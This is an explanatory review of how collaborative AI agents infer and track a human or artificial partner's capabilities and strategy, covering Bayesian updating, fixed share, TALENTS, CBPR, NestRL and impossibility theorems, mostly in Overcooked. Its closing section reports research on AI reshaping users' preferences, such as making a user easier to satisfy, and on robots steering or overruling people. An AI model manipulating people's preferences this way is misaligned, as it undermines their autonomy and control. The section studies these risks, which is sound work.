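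A method published in July 2026 describes a partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as being able to chop vegetables. After each task, the AI generates 500 possible lists. For each one, it plans how a team with those capabilities would best do the task, and it keeps the list if the plan is close enough to what the team actually did. The AI concludes that the partner has a capability if more than half of the lists kept so far include it. It then uses this estimate to plan the next task.

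This worked well in a simulated household with 20 capabilities, where the estimates were almost entirely correct after five tasks. The simulated partner could overrule the robot when their plans conflicted. At first it overruled about 75% of the robot's actions, but this fell to less than 5% when the partner had few capabilities and less than 30% when it had many.

In a version of Overcooked with 10 capabilities, the AI was still wrong about roughly two of its partner's capabilities after five tasks. It assigned its partner fewer impossible actions, but two of the three kinds of partner overruled it almost as often as before, and the third only somewhat less. Many ways of sharing the work score equally well in this game, so knowing what a partner can do is not enough to predict what they will do.

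People were even harder to assess. Fifteen participants each played 15 games of Overcooked with an assistant that followed a fixed policy, and the game limited the participants by blocking some of their actions. The original method rarely found a plan that resembled what a person had done, so it often couldn't update its estimate. Tisnikar and colleagues changed it to generate up to 50 different plans for each list of capabilities and keep the list if any plan was close to what the person had done.

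| What the player could not do | Share of capabilities wrong, one plan | Share wrong, varied plans |
|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 49% | 29% |
| Cut or deliver | 75% | 39% |
| Handle plates or deliver | 46% | 27% |

The varied plans clearly helped, but the remaining errors are large. A player who can't handle any of the three vegetables lacks three of the ten capabilities, as does a player who can't deliver or handle either of the two plates. An AI that made no estimate and assumed these players could do everything would be wrong about 30% of the capabilities, and the improved method was barely better. Tisnikar and colleagues also calculated the estimates from recordings, so none of the participants played with an assistant that used them.

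## What happens when the partner changes strategy partway through?

A cook may get tired, find a shorter route or get bored with onions. The AI doesn't cause these changes, but an AI that assumes its partner's type stays the same is slow to notice them.

### As slow to unlearn as to learn

Suppose the AI starts out considering types A and B equally likely and sees the cook fetch ten onions in a row. Each onion multiplies the odds of type A by 8/3, so the odds reach (8/3)¹⁰, or about 18,000 to 1. The cook then switches to type B's policy. Each plate divides the odds by 3.5, so the AI must see eight plates in a row before it considers type B more likely. Because a type B cook also fetches onions 30% of the time, the reversal would typically take about 17 actions.

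The longer the partner has followed the first strategy, the longer the AI takes to adjust to the second. After 100 actions by a type A cook, the AI would typically need to see about 92 actions by a type B cook before switching its estimate to type B. Until then it would keep fetching plates, and the pair would end up with one onion and one plate 30% of the time instead of 70%. That adds up to about 37 more failed rounds than if the AI had switched immediately.

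Bayes' rule is working as intended here. It calculates which single type best explains all the actions, so it doesn't matter whether the plates came at the end or were scattered throughout.

If the types are deterministic, the AI's belief can become undefined. In an example by Albrecht and colleagues, one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the partner is equally likely to be either at each step. The first A reduces the probability of the "always B" type to zero, and the first B does the same to the "always A" type. Neither type could have produced both actions, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Even if the partner switched only once, the AI could not restore the type it had ruled out, because multiplying zero by anything leaves zero.

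### Adding likelihoods instead of multiplying them

One remedy is the *sum posterior*, in which the AI adds the probabilities of the partner's actions under each type instead of multiplying them. It then multiplies each total by the type's starting probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. An action that is impossible under a type adds nothing to that type's total but doesn't erase it. In the example with deterministic types, the AI's belief in each type settles at one half, which is correct.

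With other types, the sum posterior can settle on the wrong probabilities. Albrecht and colleagues consider a partner who always plays A. One type on the AI's list does the same, and another plays A or B with equal probability. Each time the partner plays A, the correct type's score rises by 1 and the random type's by 0.5. The AI's beliefs therefore stay at 2/3 and 1/3 however long the game lasts, whereas with Bayes' rule the AI would become practically certain of the correct type.

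The kitchen types have the same problem. If the cook is always type A, the total for type A grows by an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 per action, and the total for type B grows by 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. The belief in type A settles at 0.68/(0.68 + 0.38), or 64%. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the right probabilities if, in the long run, every type acts deterministically and no two types choose the same action, a condition that few descriptions of people would meet.

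Adding the probabilities doesn't make the AI react faster either. After ten onions, the totals are 8 for type A and 3 for type B, and they become equal only after ten plates, two more than Bayes' rule needs. To react quickly, the AI must also give recent actions more weight, as Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) proposed in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*. In one version, the weights are 10 for the latest action, 9.95, 9.6, 8.65, 6.8 and 3.75 for the five before it, and 0 for anything older. With these weights, three plates are enough to reverse the belief.

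Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested a similar set of weights in a simulated game in which two players collect food on a grid. The partner changed type every 10 to 20 steps, and all the types were on the AI's list. With the weighted sum, the AI earned significantly more per step than with Bayes' rule, even when Bayes' rule used only the latest nine actions, and it did as well as an AI that always knew the partner's current type.

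### Games against 427 people

The researchers also tested an AI that used the weighted sum against visitors to a Royal Society exhibition in 2012. The AI's list contained only simple types, and the researchers expected people to switch between these types. Of the 427 participants, 186 played the Prisoner's Dilemma and 241 played rock-paper-scissors. Each person played 20 rounds against this AI and 20 against a program that learned how often the person chose each action after each outcome. The participants did not know which was which.

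In rock-paper-scissors, the AI's list of player types included one that copies the opponent's last move and one that repeats its own move unless it has just lost. The AI's winning rate was 53.7%, compared with 44.0% for the other program. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this to how quickly the AI adapts when a person changes strategy. It only has to shift its belief to another type, while the other program has to collect new frequencies for every situation.

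In over 28% of the Prisoner's Dilemma games, the AI and the person both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds. This never happened with the other program. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this difference mainly to planning, since the AI could work out how its own moves would affect each type of person. Average payoffs did not differ significantly between the two programs in either game.

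The AI estimated that people used 4.45 types per game in the Prisoner's Dilemma, keeping each for about five rounds, and 8.25 in rock-paper-scissors, keeping each for about two and a half rounds. These figures probably overstate how often people changed strategy, because they count every change in the type the AI considered most probable. The AI based this judgment on only the last six rounds, so someone choosing moves at random would seem to switch constantly. Some of the real changes may have been reactions to the AI's play.

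### Returning a little belief to every type

Another remedy, called *fixed share*, keeps Bayes' rule but never lets the belief in any type get too close to zero. Herbster and Warmuth (1998) introduced it in *Tracking the Best Expert*, a paper on combining the forecasts of several predictors when the best predictor may change. After each action, the AI does the following:

1. It updates its belief with Bayes' rule, which gives b′(θ) for each type θ.
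2. It takes a small share α, such as 5%, of the belief in every type.
3. It divides what it has taken among all the types in proportion to their starting probabilities b₀(θ).

The new belief is therefore (1 − α) · b′(θ) + α · b₀(θ). In the kitchen example, the belief in type A changes as follows.

| Actions seen | Bayes' rule | Fixed share, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| ten onions | 99.99% | 96% |
| ten onions, one plate | 99.98% | 86% |
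| ten onions, two plates | 99.9% | 62% |
| ten onions, three plates | 99.8% | 33% |
| ten onions, eight plates | 45% | 4% |

Three plates are enough to reverse the belief, or two in a variant that gives the 5% only to the other types. Seeing more onions hardly changes this, because the 5% share keeps the AI's belief in type A from rising above about 96%.

Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, describe the fixed share rule as a *hidden Markov model*, a model with an unseen state, here the partner's type, that can change randomly at each step. At each step, the partner draws a new type from the starting probabilities with probability α, and otherwise keeps the old one. Fixed share is exactly Bayes' rule for such a partner, so the AI still assumes that the partner changes at a constant rate.

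### What fixed share guarantees and what it costs

The guarantee limits the AI's *loss*, which at each step is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the AI gave to the action the partner took. It compares the AI with an ideal forecaster that knows when the partner will switch and which type fits best in each stretch between switches. If there are N types with equal starting probabilities, T actions and m stretches, Koolen and van Erven's bound becomes:

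extra loss ≤ m · ln N + (m − 1) · ln(1/α) + (T − m) · ln(1/(1 − α))

The first term arises because the AI has to identify a type in each stretch. The second term grows with each switch, and the third grows slightly with each step without a switch. The bound holds for any sequence of actions, even if none of the types is correct.

Suppose a cook behaves as type A for 100 actions and then as type B for 100 more. With two types and a share of 5%, the bound on the extra loss is 1.4 + 3.0 + 10.2, or about 14.5. With Bayes' rule alone, the extra loss would typically be about 54.

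If the partner never changes, fixed share does worse than Bayes' rule. Its bound on the extra loss is 10.9 for 200 actions and rises by 0.05 with every further action. Under Bayes' rule, the extra loss is at most ln N (0.7 here) however long the game lasts, as Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note. The difference in the kitchen is small. After ten onions, an AI using fixed share expects another onion with probability 0.78 instead of nearly 0.80.

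The AI will also raise false alarms. A type A cook fetches three plates in a row about once every 155 actions, and the AI mistakes this for a change of strategy. The mistake is usually short, because the AI's belief in type A returns to 56% once the cook fetches an onion. In the variant that needs only two plates to detect a change, false alarms come about once every 30 actions.

A smaller share reduces this drawback but makes the AI slower to notice a real change. Herbster and Warmuth's bound on the extra loss rises with the number of switches, but only logarithmically with the length of the game. This result requires a share that suits how often the partner switches, which the AI seldom knows in advance. Koolen and van Erven point to methods for learning the share from the data. None of these bounds limits how many points the AI loses, since an AI that predicts well can still choose a poor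 response.

Types that learn may also adjust slowly after a switch, because they still count what the partner did before it. Suppose the AI's list includes a model that estimates the chance that the cook's next trip is for an onion as the fraction of past trips that were for onions. If the cook fetches 80 onions in 100 trips, then switches to type B's policy and fetches 6 in the next 20, the model's estimate is still 72%. A fresh copy that had seen only the last 20 trips would estimate 30%. Starting a fresh copy at every step would solve this, but the growing number of copies would slow the computation. Koolen and van Erven show how to get the same benefit without the slowdown, provided that each learning model is a hidden Markov model with a finite number of states.

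*Change-point detection* directly estimates when the partner changed strategy. In its Bayesian form, the AI keeps a probability for each possible length of time since the last change, so that it can discount observations from before the change. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026), which studies robots whose partner may switch type once during a task, argues that this method is suited to establishing that a change has happened, but was not designed to give a robot a fast signal while it is moving. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes another detector, which turns the likelihoods of the types over time into an image and uses an image-recognition network to find the change. The survey also mentions the simpler option of having teammates tell the AI what has changed.

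### TALENTS: fixed share with learned types

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* also uses fixed share. Its agent, TALENTS, practises with imitations of grouped recordings and plays a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, three cooking stations and orders that expire.

The recordings came from 500 to 700 games between artificial players. In one set, the researchers had rewarded or penalized each player for particular chores, such as washing plates. The network reduced 50 steps of a player's behaviour to eight numbers and learned to predict the next 50 actions from them. The clustering program chose the number of groups based on how well separated they were, and settled on 11 in one kitchen. An agent trained with 11 groups scored 866 points there, compared with 651 for a single group and 649 for 16. During practice, the agent was given its partner's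 group and learned which actions to favour or avoid with each group.

TALENTS has to infer which group a new partner belongs to. Each group serves as a type and predicts the partner's next action. The agent updates its belief by fixed share, then plays its response to the most probable group. It uses a share of 40% and raises each likelihood to the power of 0.2, which weakens the evidence from any single action. With these settings in the kitchen example, ten onions would raise the belief in type A to less than 60%, and two plates would then make the other type more probable. This belief would be much too uncertain for an agent that planned with its full belief, but TALENTS only uses the most probable group.

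The researchers tested it with 12 artificial partners not used in training. They compared it with GAMMA, which also trains with generated partners but doesn't sort them into groups, and with a single policy trained as a best response to the whole population. The table gives average scores for agents trained with the chore-based players.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
|---|---|---|---|
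| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS did worse than the single policy in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can work alone. The researchers suggest that it trained too often with unhelpful partners, earned few points with them, and so learned little.

To test fixed share itself, they replaced the partner halfway through a 2,400-step game. A version of TALENTS without the sharing step failed to update its belief and scored lower in the second half. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, a shorter paper on the same agent, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain that this version's belief in the original partner had grown too strong for it to recover.

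Agents that adapt only between games are too slow when the partner changes strategy partway through. PACE, one such agent, averaged 313 points, compared with 606 for TALENTS. *CooT* (2025) reports that another agent also took several games to adapt. After a sudden change of partner, it needed 3.67 games on average, and at most six, to score as well as it would have with the new partner from the start.

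TALENTS also outscored GAMMA and the single policy in the study with 119 people, who each played a four-minute game with all three agents. People rated its teamwork as more fluent than the single policy's and trusted it more. But nobody played with the version that lacked the sharing step, so we can't tell from the study how much of the advantage came from tracking changes rather than from better training. The agents also had to slow down to match people, who take three or four actions in the time an agent normally takes ten.

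### Tracking the current subtask

A person who has been filling a pot will start serving when the soup is ready. An AI that treats the person's current task as a fixed trait will interpret this as a change of strategy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Stationary Policies*, avoid the problem by tracking only what the person is doing at the moment. Their method, Collaborative Bayesian Policy Reuse (CBPR), assumes that people vary widely but that a given kitchen offers only a few subtasks. In most of their Overcooked kitchens, these subtasks are placing onions, delivering soup, doing both, and "others".

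Before playing with a person, the AI learns a model of each subtask and trains a separate policy to go with it. It also tests every policy with every subtask to measure how the scores vary. During a game, it keeps a queue of the person's latest actions and calculates how probable they are under each subtask. It then chooses the policy most likely to beat the best average score it currently expects, the same rule that Görür and colleagues' factory robot used.

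A queue of 20 actions worked best overall. Each action stays in the queue for 20 steps and the AI updates its belief at every step, so it counts the same action up to 20 times and becomes more confident than the evidence justifies. The AI also mixes in its belief from earlier games, which helps it recover after a change. This resembles fixed share, except that the weight on the earlier belief shrinks as the game goes on.

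Wang and colleagues paired CBPR with scripted partners that switched subtasks at intervals ranging from every 100 steps to every two games. In most cases, CBPR outscored three agents that each used a single policy. They also prove that CBPR converges to the best policy, but the proof assumes that the person keeps to one subtask until the AI's belief has settled. The proof therefore gives no upper limit on how long the AI takes to notice a switch.

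CBPR needed the "others" category, which it models as a player acting at random, to work well with weak partners. In one kitchen, it averaged 669 points with low-skilled artificial partners when its list held three subtasks and "others", but only 40 without "others". Expanding the list to seven subtasks raised the average only to 690, so recognizing unfamiliar behaviour mattered far more than having a longer list.

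Twenty-five volunteers, divided among four kitchens, also played with CBPR and the three other agents. CBPR scored significantly higher in nine of the twelve comparisons, although each kitchen had only about six people. In one game, CBPR was holding a dish, ready to serve, when the person picked up the soup first. CBPR put the dish down and started filling the pot again, whereas an agent trained with a fixed model of human play kept holding its dish.

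## What happens when the partner is adapting to the AI?

So far, the partner has changed strategy for reasons unrelated to the AI. But people also respond to what the AI does, so an AI that adapts to a person may change the behaviour it has just learned to predict.

### Two cooks who keep swapping recipes

Suppose an AI and a human are cooking together, and each can start tomato soup or onion soup. They choose at the same moment and score a point only if they choose the same soup. In the first round, the AI picks tomato and the human picks onion. Each then assumes that the other will repeat their last choice, and switches to match it.

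| Round | AI | Human | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tomato | onion | 0 |
| 2 | onion | tomato | 0 |
| 3 | tomato | onion | 0 |
| 4 | onion | tomato | 0 |

This can go on forever. In every round, each cook plays the best response to what the other did last time, and misses.

The human always copies the AI's last recipe, but an AI that considers only memoryless types can't learn this, even from a longer record. It will find that the human makes each soup half the time and conclude that both are equally likely next. An AI with "copies my last recipe" on its list could score in the next round by making the same soup twice.

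The pair would also match if either cook stayed put while the other switched. If each switches with probability one half after a miss, exactly one switches half the time, so they need two more rounds on average. They fail only when both always adapt in the same way at the same time, or when neither adapts.

*Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a version of Overcooked with several recipes. When their partners adapted to them, agents trained by standard methods kept switching back and forth between recipes and never settled on one.

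### What the AI could have earned

Researchers often judge a learner by its *regret*, the reward it missed by not following the best fixed strategy from the start. They usually calculate it by replaying the partner's recorded actions. In the example, the human made tomato soup in half the rounds, so an AI that always made tomato soup would have matched half of the recorded choices. By this measure, the regret is half a point per round.

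But the human would have chosen differently. A human who copies the AI would have made tomato soup from the second round on, so the pair would have scored in every round after the first. The true loss is nearly one point per round. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, call this second measure *adaptive regret* because it accounts for how the partner would have reacted.

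### No learner can cooperate with everyone

Loftin and Oliehoek asked whether any learning algorithm can bring its adaptive regret down to zero with every possible partner. This is trivially impossible with a partner who never forgives, since one early mistake does permanent damage, so they considered only forgiving partners, which they call *open-ended*. If an AI commits to one recipe forever with such a partner, its average reward will eventually be the same whatever happened before.

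Even a forgiving partner can be slow to respond. Suppose the partner always makes the soup that the AI has made most often so far. If the AI has made tomato soup 100 times, it must make onion soup 101 times before the partner follows. An AI that tries onion soup for 50 rounds will score nothing and may wrongly conclude that this partner never makes it. Earlier algorithms guarantee low regret if a trial of some fixed length is always long enough, but with this partner the trial may need to be longer the later it starts.

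The main theorem is that no algorithm succeeds with all forgiving partners. For every learning algorithm, there is a game with three or more recipes and a forgiving partner with whom the algorithm earns less than the best single recipe would have earned. The proof builds the partner to suit the algorithm. With ten recipes, it works like this:

- *The algorithm eventually settles on one recipe.* The partner chooses at random until the AI has almost certainly settled. After that, the partner matches only the recipe that the AI was least likely to settle on, and answers any other at random. The AI has at most a one in ten chance of having picked the right recipe, so it averages about 0.2 points per round or less. The right recipe would have earned 1.
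- *The algorithm never stops exploring.* The partner predicts when the AI will next change recipe and chooses at random until that moment has passed. Any recipe would earn 1 point per round if the AI kept to it, but the AI nearly always gives up too soon and averages about 0.1.

An algorithm might also decide at random whether to settle or keep exploring. Combining the two partners covers this case and gives a smaller minimum shortfall. This minimum is about 0.06 points per round with three recipes and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of recipes grows.

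These partners know the AI's algorithm in advance and act to defeat it, which no ordinary collaborator does. If the algorithm makes random choices, the partner's strategy may be impossible to compute. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable forgiving partner. Their theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show how often an AI would fail with people.

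Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that the partner adapts because doing so is a good response to some plausible belief about the AI. One way to make this precise is a *cognitive hierarchy*, in which partners at level 0 do not adapt and those at each higher level respond to the levels below. These levels resemble the depths of reasoning that Mu and colleagues' system tracks. Loftin and Oliehoek left it to others to design algorithms for such partners.

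### When accurate prediction and optimal play conflict

Even if both players are rational, a partner who is also learning may not be on the AI's list of types. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, if both players have diverse enough beliefs and act optimally on them, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not occur.

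For example, suppose each cook's list contains exactly the memoryless policies. Each cook watches the other, works out which policy fits, and responds to it. Doing this uses the history of the game, so neither cook's policy is on the other's list. Adding such learners to both lists may not help, because the best response to a list that includes learners may be a more complicated strategy that is also missing. Nachbar (2005) proved a more general version in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*: if the players can learn to forecast anything on each other's lists, and the lists are rich enough, then neither list contains any of the other player's best responses.

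*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes the same conflict as a feedback loop. One player predicts what the other will do and acts on the prediction, the other notices and changes course, and the prediction fails. In some games, the players' forecasts remain substantially wrong for a fixed share of the time, however long they play. *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* adds the condition that the players must be sufficiently uncertain about each other's payoffs. Two cooks who know that they share one score do not meet this condition.

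*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) offers a more hopeful result for shared tasks. Norman argues that players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every possible strategy. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn to reach an equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games. This doesn't contradict Loftin and Oliehoek's result, which doesn't require partners to be rational.

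### Guarantees when the partner changes slowly

Another approach assumes a limit on how fast the partner changes, but nothing about why. Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019) give the example of a driver getting used to a car's autopilot in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*. The AI and the person share a task for T episodes. Each follows one memoryless policy throughout an episode, then sees the policy the other used.

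The person's policy can change between episodes by at most an amount proportional to 1/T^α, where T is the number of episodes and α is greater than 0. If α = 1, the total change stays below a fixed limit, however many episodes there are. For example, a cook could drift once from fetching onions to fetching plates.

The AI bases its policy on recent episodes and gives extra weight to the latest one, for much the same reason that fixed share discounts old evidence. A longer window contains more evidence, but more of it is out of date. In the proof, the window grows in proportion to T^(4α/7), which is about 50 episodes when T = 1,000 and α = 1, ignoring constant factors. The AI also averages over all the shorter windows so that its own policy doesn't change abruptly, because a person might react badly if it did.

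With this method, the AI's total regret grows in proportion to T^(1 − 3α/7), or to T^(1/4) if that is larger. The regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. With α = 1, ten times as many episodes divide it by about 2.7.

If the person can make large changes every episode, the guarantee no longer holds. Radanovic and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm with low regret would then also solve agnostic parity learning, which requires learning a hidden odd-or-even rule from unreliable data. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can do this. The two cooks who swap recipes are an extreme case, since each replaces their whole policy every round.

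This guarantee uses the usual kind of regret, which assumes the partner would have followed the same policies whatever the AI did. To draw conclusions about the score the pair earns, Radanovic and colleagues add a condition called *smoothness*. Roughly, if the AI does its part of an optimal plan, a partner who does something else must not be able to ruin the result completely. When this condition holds, the pair earns at least a fixed fraction of the best possible score in the long run. The soup game fails the condition because the pair earns nothing when the AI makes tomato soup and the partner makes onion soup, so the guaranteed fraction is zero.

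The method also requires the AI to see the partner's whole policy after each episode. A person reveals only the actions they take, so this is realistic only when episodes are long.

### Making adaptability the type

A partner who adapts can still be modelled as a fixed type if the type describes how they adapt, as with the cook who always copies the AI's last recipe. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that does this by estimating each person's *adaptability*.

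In their model, the person remembers only the last few steps and uses them to work out which plan the robot is following. If the robot's plan differs from the person's own, the person switches to it with some probability. That probability is the person's adaptability, which the robot treats as fixed but unknown. Assuming a limited memory keeps the robot's planning manageable.

In one task, a person and a robot carry a table together. The person may want to turn it one way when the robot's information favours the other. Suppose the robot's way is worth 10 points and the person's way 7, and they lose one point each time the robot insists and the person doesn't give way. The person is either adaptable, giving way with probability 0.8 each time, or stubborn, giving way with probability 0.2. The robot starts out believing the two types are equally likely.

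| Refusals so far | Belief that the person is adaptable | Chance the person gives way next | Value of insisting once more | Value of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 8.0 | 7 |
| 1 | 20% | 32% | 7.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 6% | 24% | 6.9 | 7 |

The robot should insist twice and then yield. Both attempts also test whether the partner will adapt. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe similar planned behaviour, in which the robot guides people it infers to be adaptable and follows the others.

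Nikolaidis and colleagues measured trust in a related task, in which people used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles. The person initially preferred the left bottle, while the robot rated the right one higher. The arm first moved straight ahead to test whether the person would go along with it. They compared this robot with one that always followed the person and one that always went to the right bottle.

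The robot that never yielded performed best by definition, because performance meant reaching the bottle it had chosen, but people trusted it less. The robot that estimated adaptability performed better than the one that always followed, since many people did adapt, and people trusted the two about equally.

### What people think the AI is trying to do

A person can adapt to the AI only by forming some idea of what it is doing. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fire that a person and an AI can put out only if one fetches an extinguisher and the other connects a hydrant. The hydrant is closer to the person. An AI that expects the person to take the nearest tool will make the long trip to the extinguisher. But if the person watches the AI and adjusts, the AI can walk towards the hydrant, and the person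 will fetch the extinguisher instead.

To model people, Yu and colleagues first recorded 190 people walking to assigned goals on a grid and trained a model to imitate them. It predicted 79% of the actions in new recordings, compared with 45% for a model that assumed people take the shortest path. They then modelled a person who watches a partner and uses Bayes' rule to infer the partner's goal, assuming the partner moves the way people do.

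This second model also helped an AI make its goal easier to recognize. In a test with 300 people, observers guessed an ordinary agent's goal correctly about 55% to 60% of the time, slightly better than chance. They did significantly better when the AI had practised moving in ways that the model could easily interpret.

In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five AI agents. The two players could not talk, and they scored if they reached goals of the same type without colliding. The agent trained with the model of people's beliefs scored significantly higher than all the others, including one trained with the imitation model alone.

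The belief-based agent assumes that people try to infer its goal. With simulated people who did, it scored 0.77 and the imitation-based agent scored 0.66. With simulated people who ignored the AI, the belief-based agent scored 0.58, below the imitation-based agent's 0.63. Yu and colleagues also assume that people's way of interpreting the AI stays the same, although long experience with an AI could change it.

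### NestRL: training with partners who adapt

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, turn the cognitive hierarchy into a training method. Their kitchen has three recipes, each of which needs one ingredient from either side of a counter that the cooks can't cross. Neither cook can finish a dish alone, and they have 40 steps to deliver one. Training has three levels:

1. Level-0 agents follow handwritten rules. Each makes one particular recipe and ignores what its partner does.
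2. Level-1 agents learn by playing with the level-0 agents. They don't know which recipe their partner will make, so they learn to adapt to it.
3. The level-2 agent, which is the AI that will work with people, learns by playing with ten level-1 agents. It doesn't know which one it has, and all of them respond to what it does.

The agents at each level stay frozen while the next level learns. The formal model is an *interactive POMDP*, in which the hidden state includes the partner's beliefs about the AI. Solving it exactly is impractical, so the agent uses a learned summary of the game so far, as MeLIBA does.

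### What the theorem rules out

Freezing the lower levels prevents a common failure. Two agents that learn together may develop private signals, such as a step to the left that means "tomato". Biswas and colleagues define a *signalling convention* as a solution that relies on arbitrary behaviour of this kind and fails with partners from every other solution. They prove that nested training never produces one, given three assumptions:

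- The handwritten level-0 policies contain no signalling conventions.
- At each level, the agent finds the policy with the highest average reward across at least two partners from the level below. There must also be a single policy that is the best possible match for every one of those partners.
- The partners from the level below stay frozen.

The proof goes up one level at a time. Under the second assumption, the level-1 agent plays as well as possible with every level-0 agent. A signalling policy works only with partners who share its signals. The level-0 agents have no signals, so the level-1 agent cannot be using a signalling policy. The same argument then applies to level 2.

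The second assumption is demanding because an agent that doesn't know its partner's recipe can do as well as one that does only if it can safely wait before doing anything irreversible. The theorem also rules out only one kind of failure, so an agent with no private signals may still coordinate badly with people.

The experiments fit the theorem. Agents that had learned together succeeded in 100% of games with their own partners but only 19% with partners from other training runs. With NestRL, the success rate fell by about 14 percentage points from familiar to unfamiliar partners.

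### Waiting, leading and probing

Biswas and colleagues tested NestRL with ten new level-1 partners. They also trained several existing kinds of agent, both with fixed level-0 partners and with adaptive level-1 partners. The table shows how often four of these kinds of agent succeeded with the new adaptive partners.

| Agent | Trained with fixed partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
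| NestRL's own network | 63% | 82% |
| PACE, which learns to identify its partner | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist, a plain network with memory | 53% | 87% |
| LIAMX, which learns to predict its partner | 35% | 92% |

The choice of training partners mattered more than the agent's design, and NestRL's own network did not perform best. However, the test partners came from the same procedure as the adaptive training partners, so the test favoured the agents in the right-hand column.

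The agents' behaviour explains much of the improvement. Level-1 agents learned to wait, and committed to a recipe after their level-0 partner in 86% of episodes. If both agents waited, they would make no progress, so the level-2 agent learned to lead. It committed first in 80% of episodes, and when it did, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe 84% of the time. This division of roles let the pair avoid the two cooks' endless swapping.

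Leading works less well if the partner can't follow. In a second kitchen with six recipes, each partner could make only two. The level-2 agent learned to test its partner by picking up one ingredient and holding it. Partners who could use that ingredient picked up one of their own after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who couldn't.

The first ingredient was suitable in 87% of episodes, perhaps because the agent remembered earlier episodes with the same partner, and most of its success came from these episodes. When the first ingredient was unsuitable, the agent switched to a suitable one in 61% of those episodes. It succeeded in 21% of the episodes where it switched and never succeeded without switching.

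NestRL succeeded in 77% of games in this kitchen, while agents trained with fixed partners succeeded in between 28% and 41%. GPT-6.1, a language model with no training on the task, did better than NestRL in the first kitchen, with a success rate of 89%. In the second kitchen its success rate was only 33%, although it rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth.

### Twenty-five people in the kitchen

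The user study compared NestRL with the version of PACE trained with fixed partners. Twenty-five people played two rounds of five episodes with each agent in the three-recipe kitchen. They delivered the dish in 80% of episodes with NestRL and 52% with PACE, a significant difference. The delivery rate rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed roughly flat with PACE.

People rated NestRL as more adaptive, at 4.4 out of 7 compared with 2.6, and felt less rushed when playing with it. They also rated it as more proactive, but that difference was not significant.

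The study doesn't show whether the nested training or the different network made the difference, because nobody played with PACE after nested training or with NestRL's network after ordinary training. The delivery rate also depends on both players. People can learn a partner's habits within minutes, so the rate may have risen as much because they adapted to NestRL as because it adapted to them.

Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may not adapt by reasoning about how their partner reasons, and that they did not model partners above level 1. A person who also insists on leading would be a harder test than one who waits.

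### Steering people, knowingly or not

An agent influences its partner when it commits first so that the partner will follow. This is harmless in the three-recipe kitchen, because all the recipes earn the same reward and the pair only has to agree on one.

An AI that assumes its partner is fixed can influence people too, but it doesn't model that influence. Suppose a cook starts out fetching onions 60% of the time and gradually learns to fetch whatever the AI leaves. The AI estimates 60%, so it always fetches plates. Soon the cook fetches onions 95% of the time. The AI's estimate rises to match, and the data seem to confirm a habit that the AI created. The AI has no way of finding out whether the cook would have preferred to handle the plates.

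The problem is more serious when the AI influences what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues extend the MDP so that the person's reward function can change, partly because of the AI's actions. They show that training methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward an AI for changing those preferences in ways the person may not want. For example, an AI that is rewarded for satisfying its user could score well by making the user easier to satisfy. They also compare eight ways of defining what such an AI should aim for, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful.

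Modelling the robot's influence on a person lets a designer limit that influence, but it also lets the robot steer the person deliberately. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' model of human adaptation, the robot maximizes its own reward function, which may differ from the person's. In another of their models, the person's reward function gradually comes to match the robot's, and the robot may fail on purpose so that the person learns something. A robot that estimates adaptability will also overrule the most accommodating people most often, so they will lose the most if it is wrong about which way is better.

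There is still a good case for some steering. The robot may have information that the person lacks, such as which bottle is heavier and should be moved first. If the pair can't talk, one partner may need to lead, and an AI whose movements make its intentions clear gives people more to base their own choices on. Steering is easier to defend when the person can notice it and refuse, as people could with the robot arm that gave way if they kept pushing the joystick to the left.

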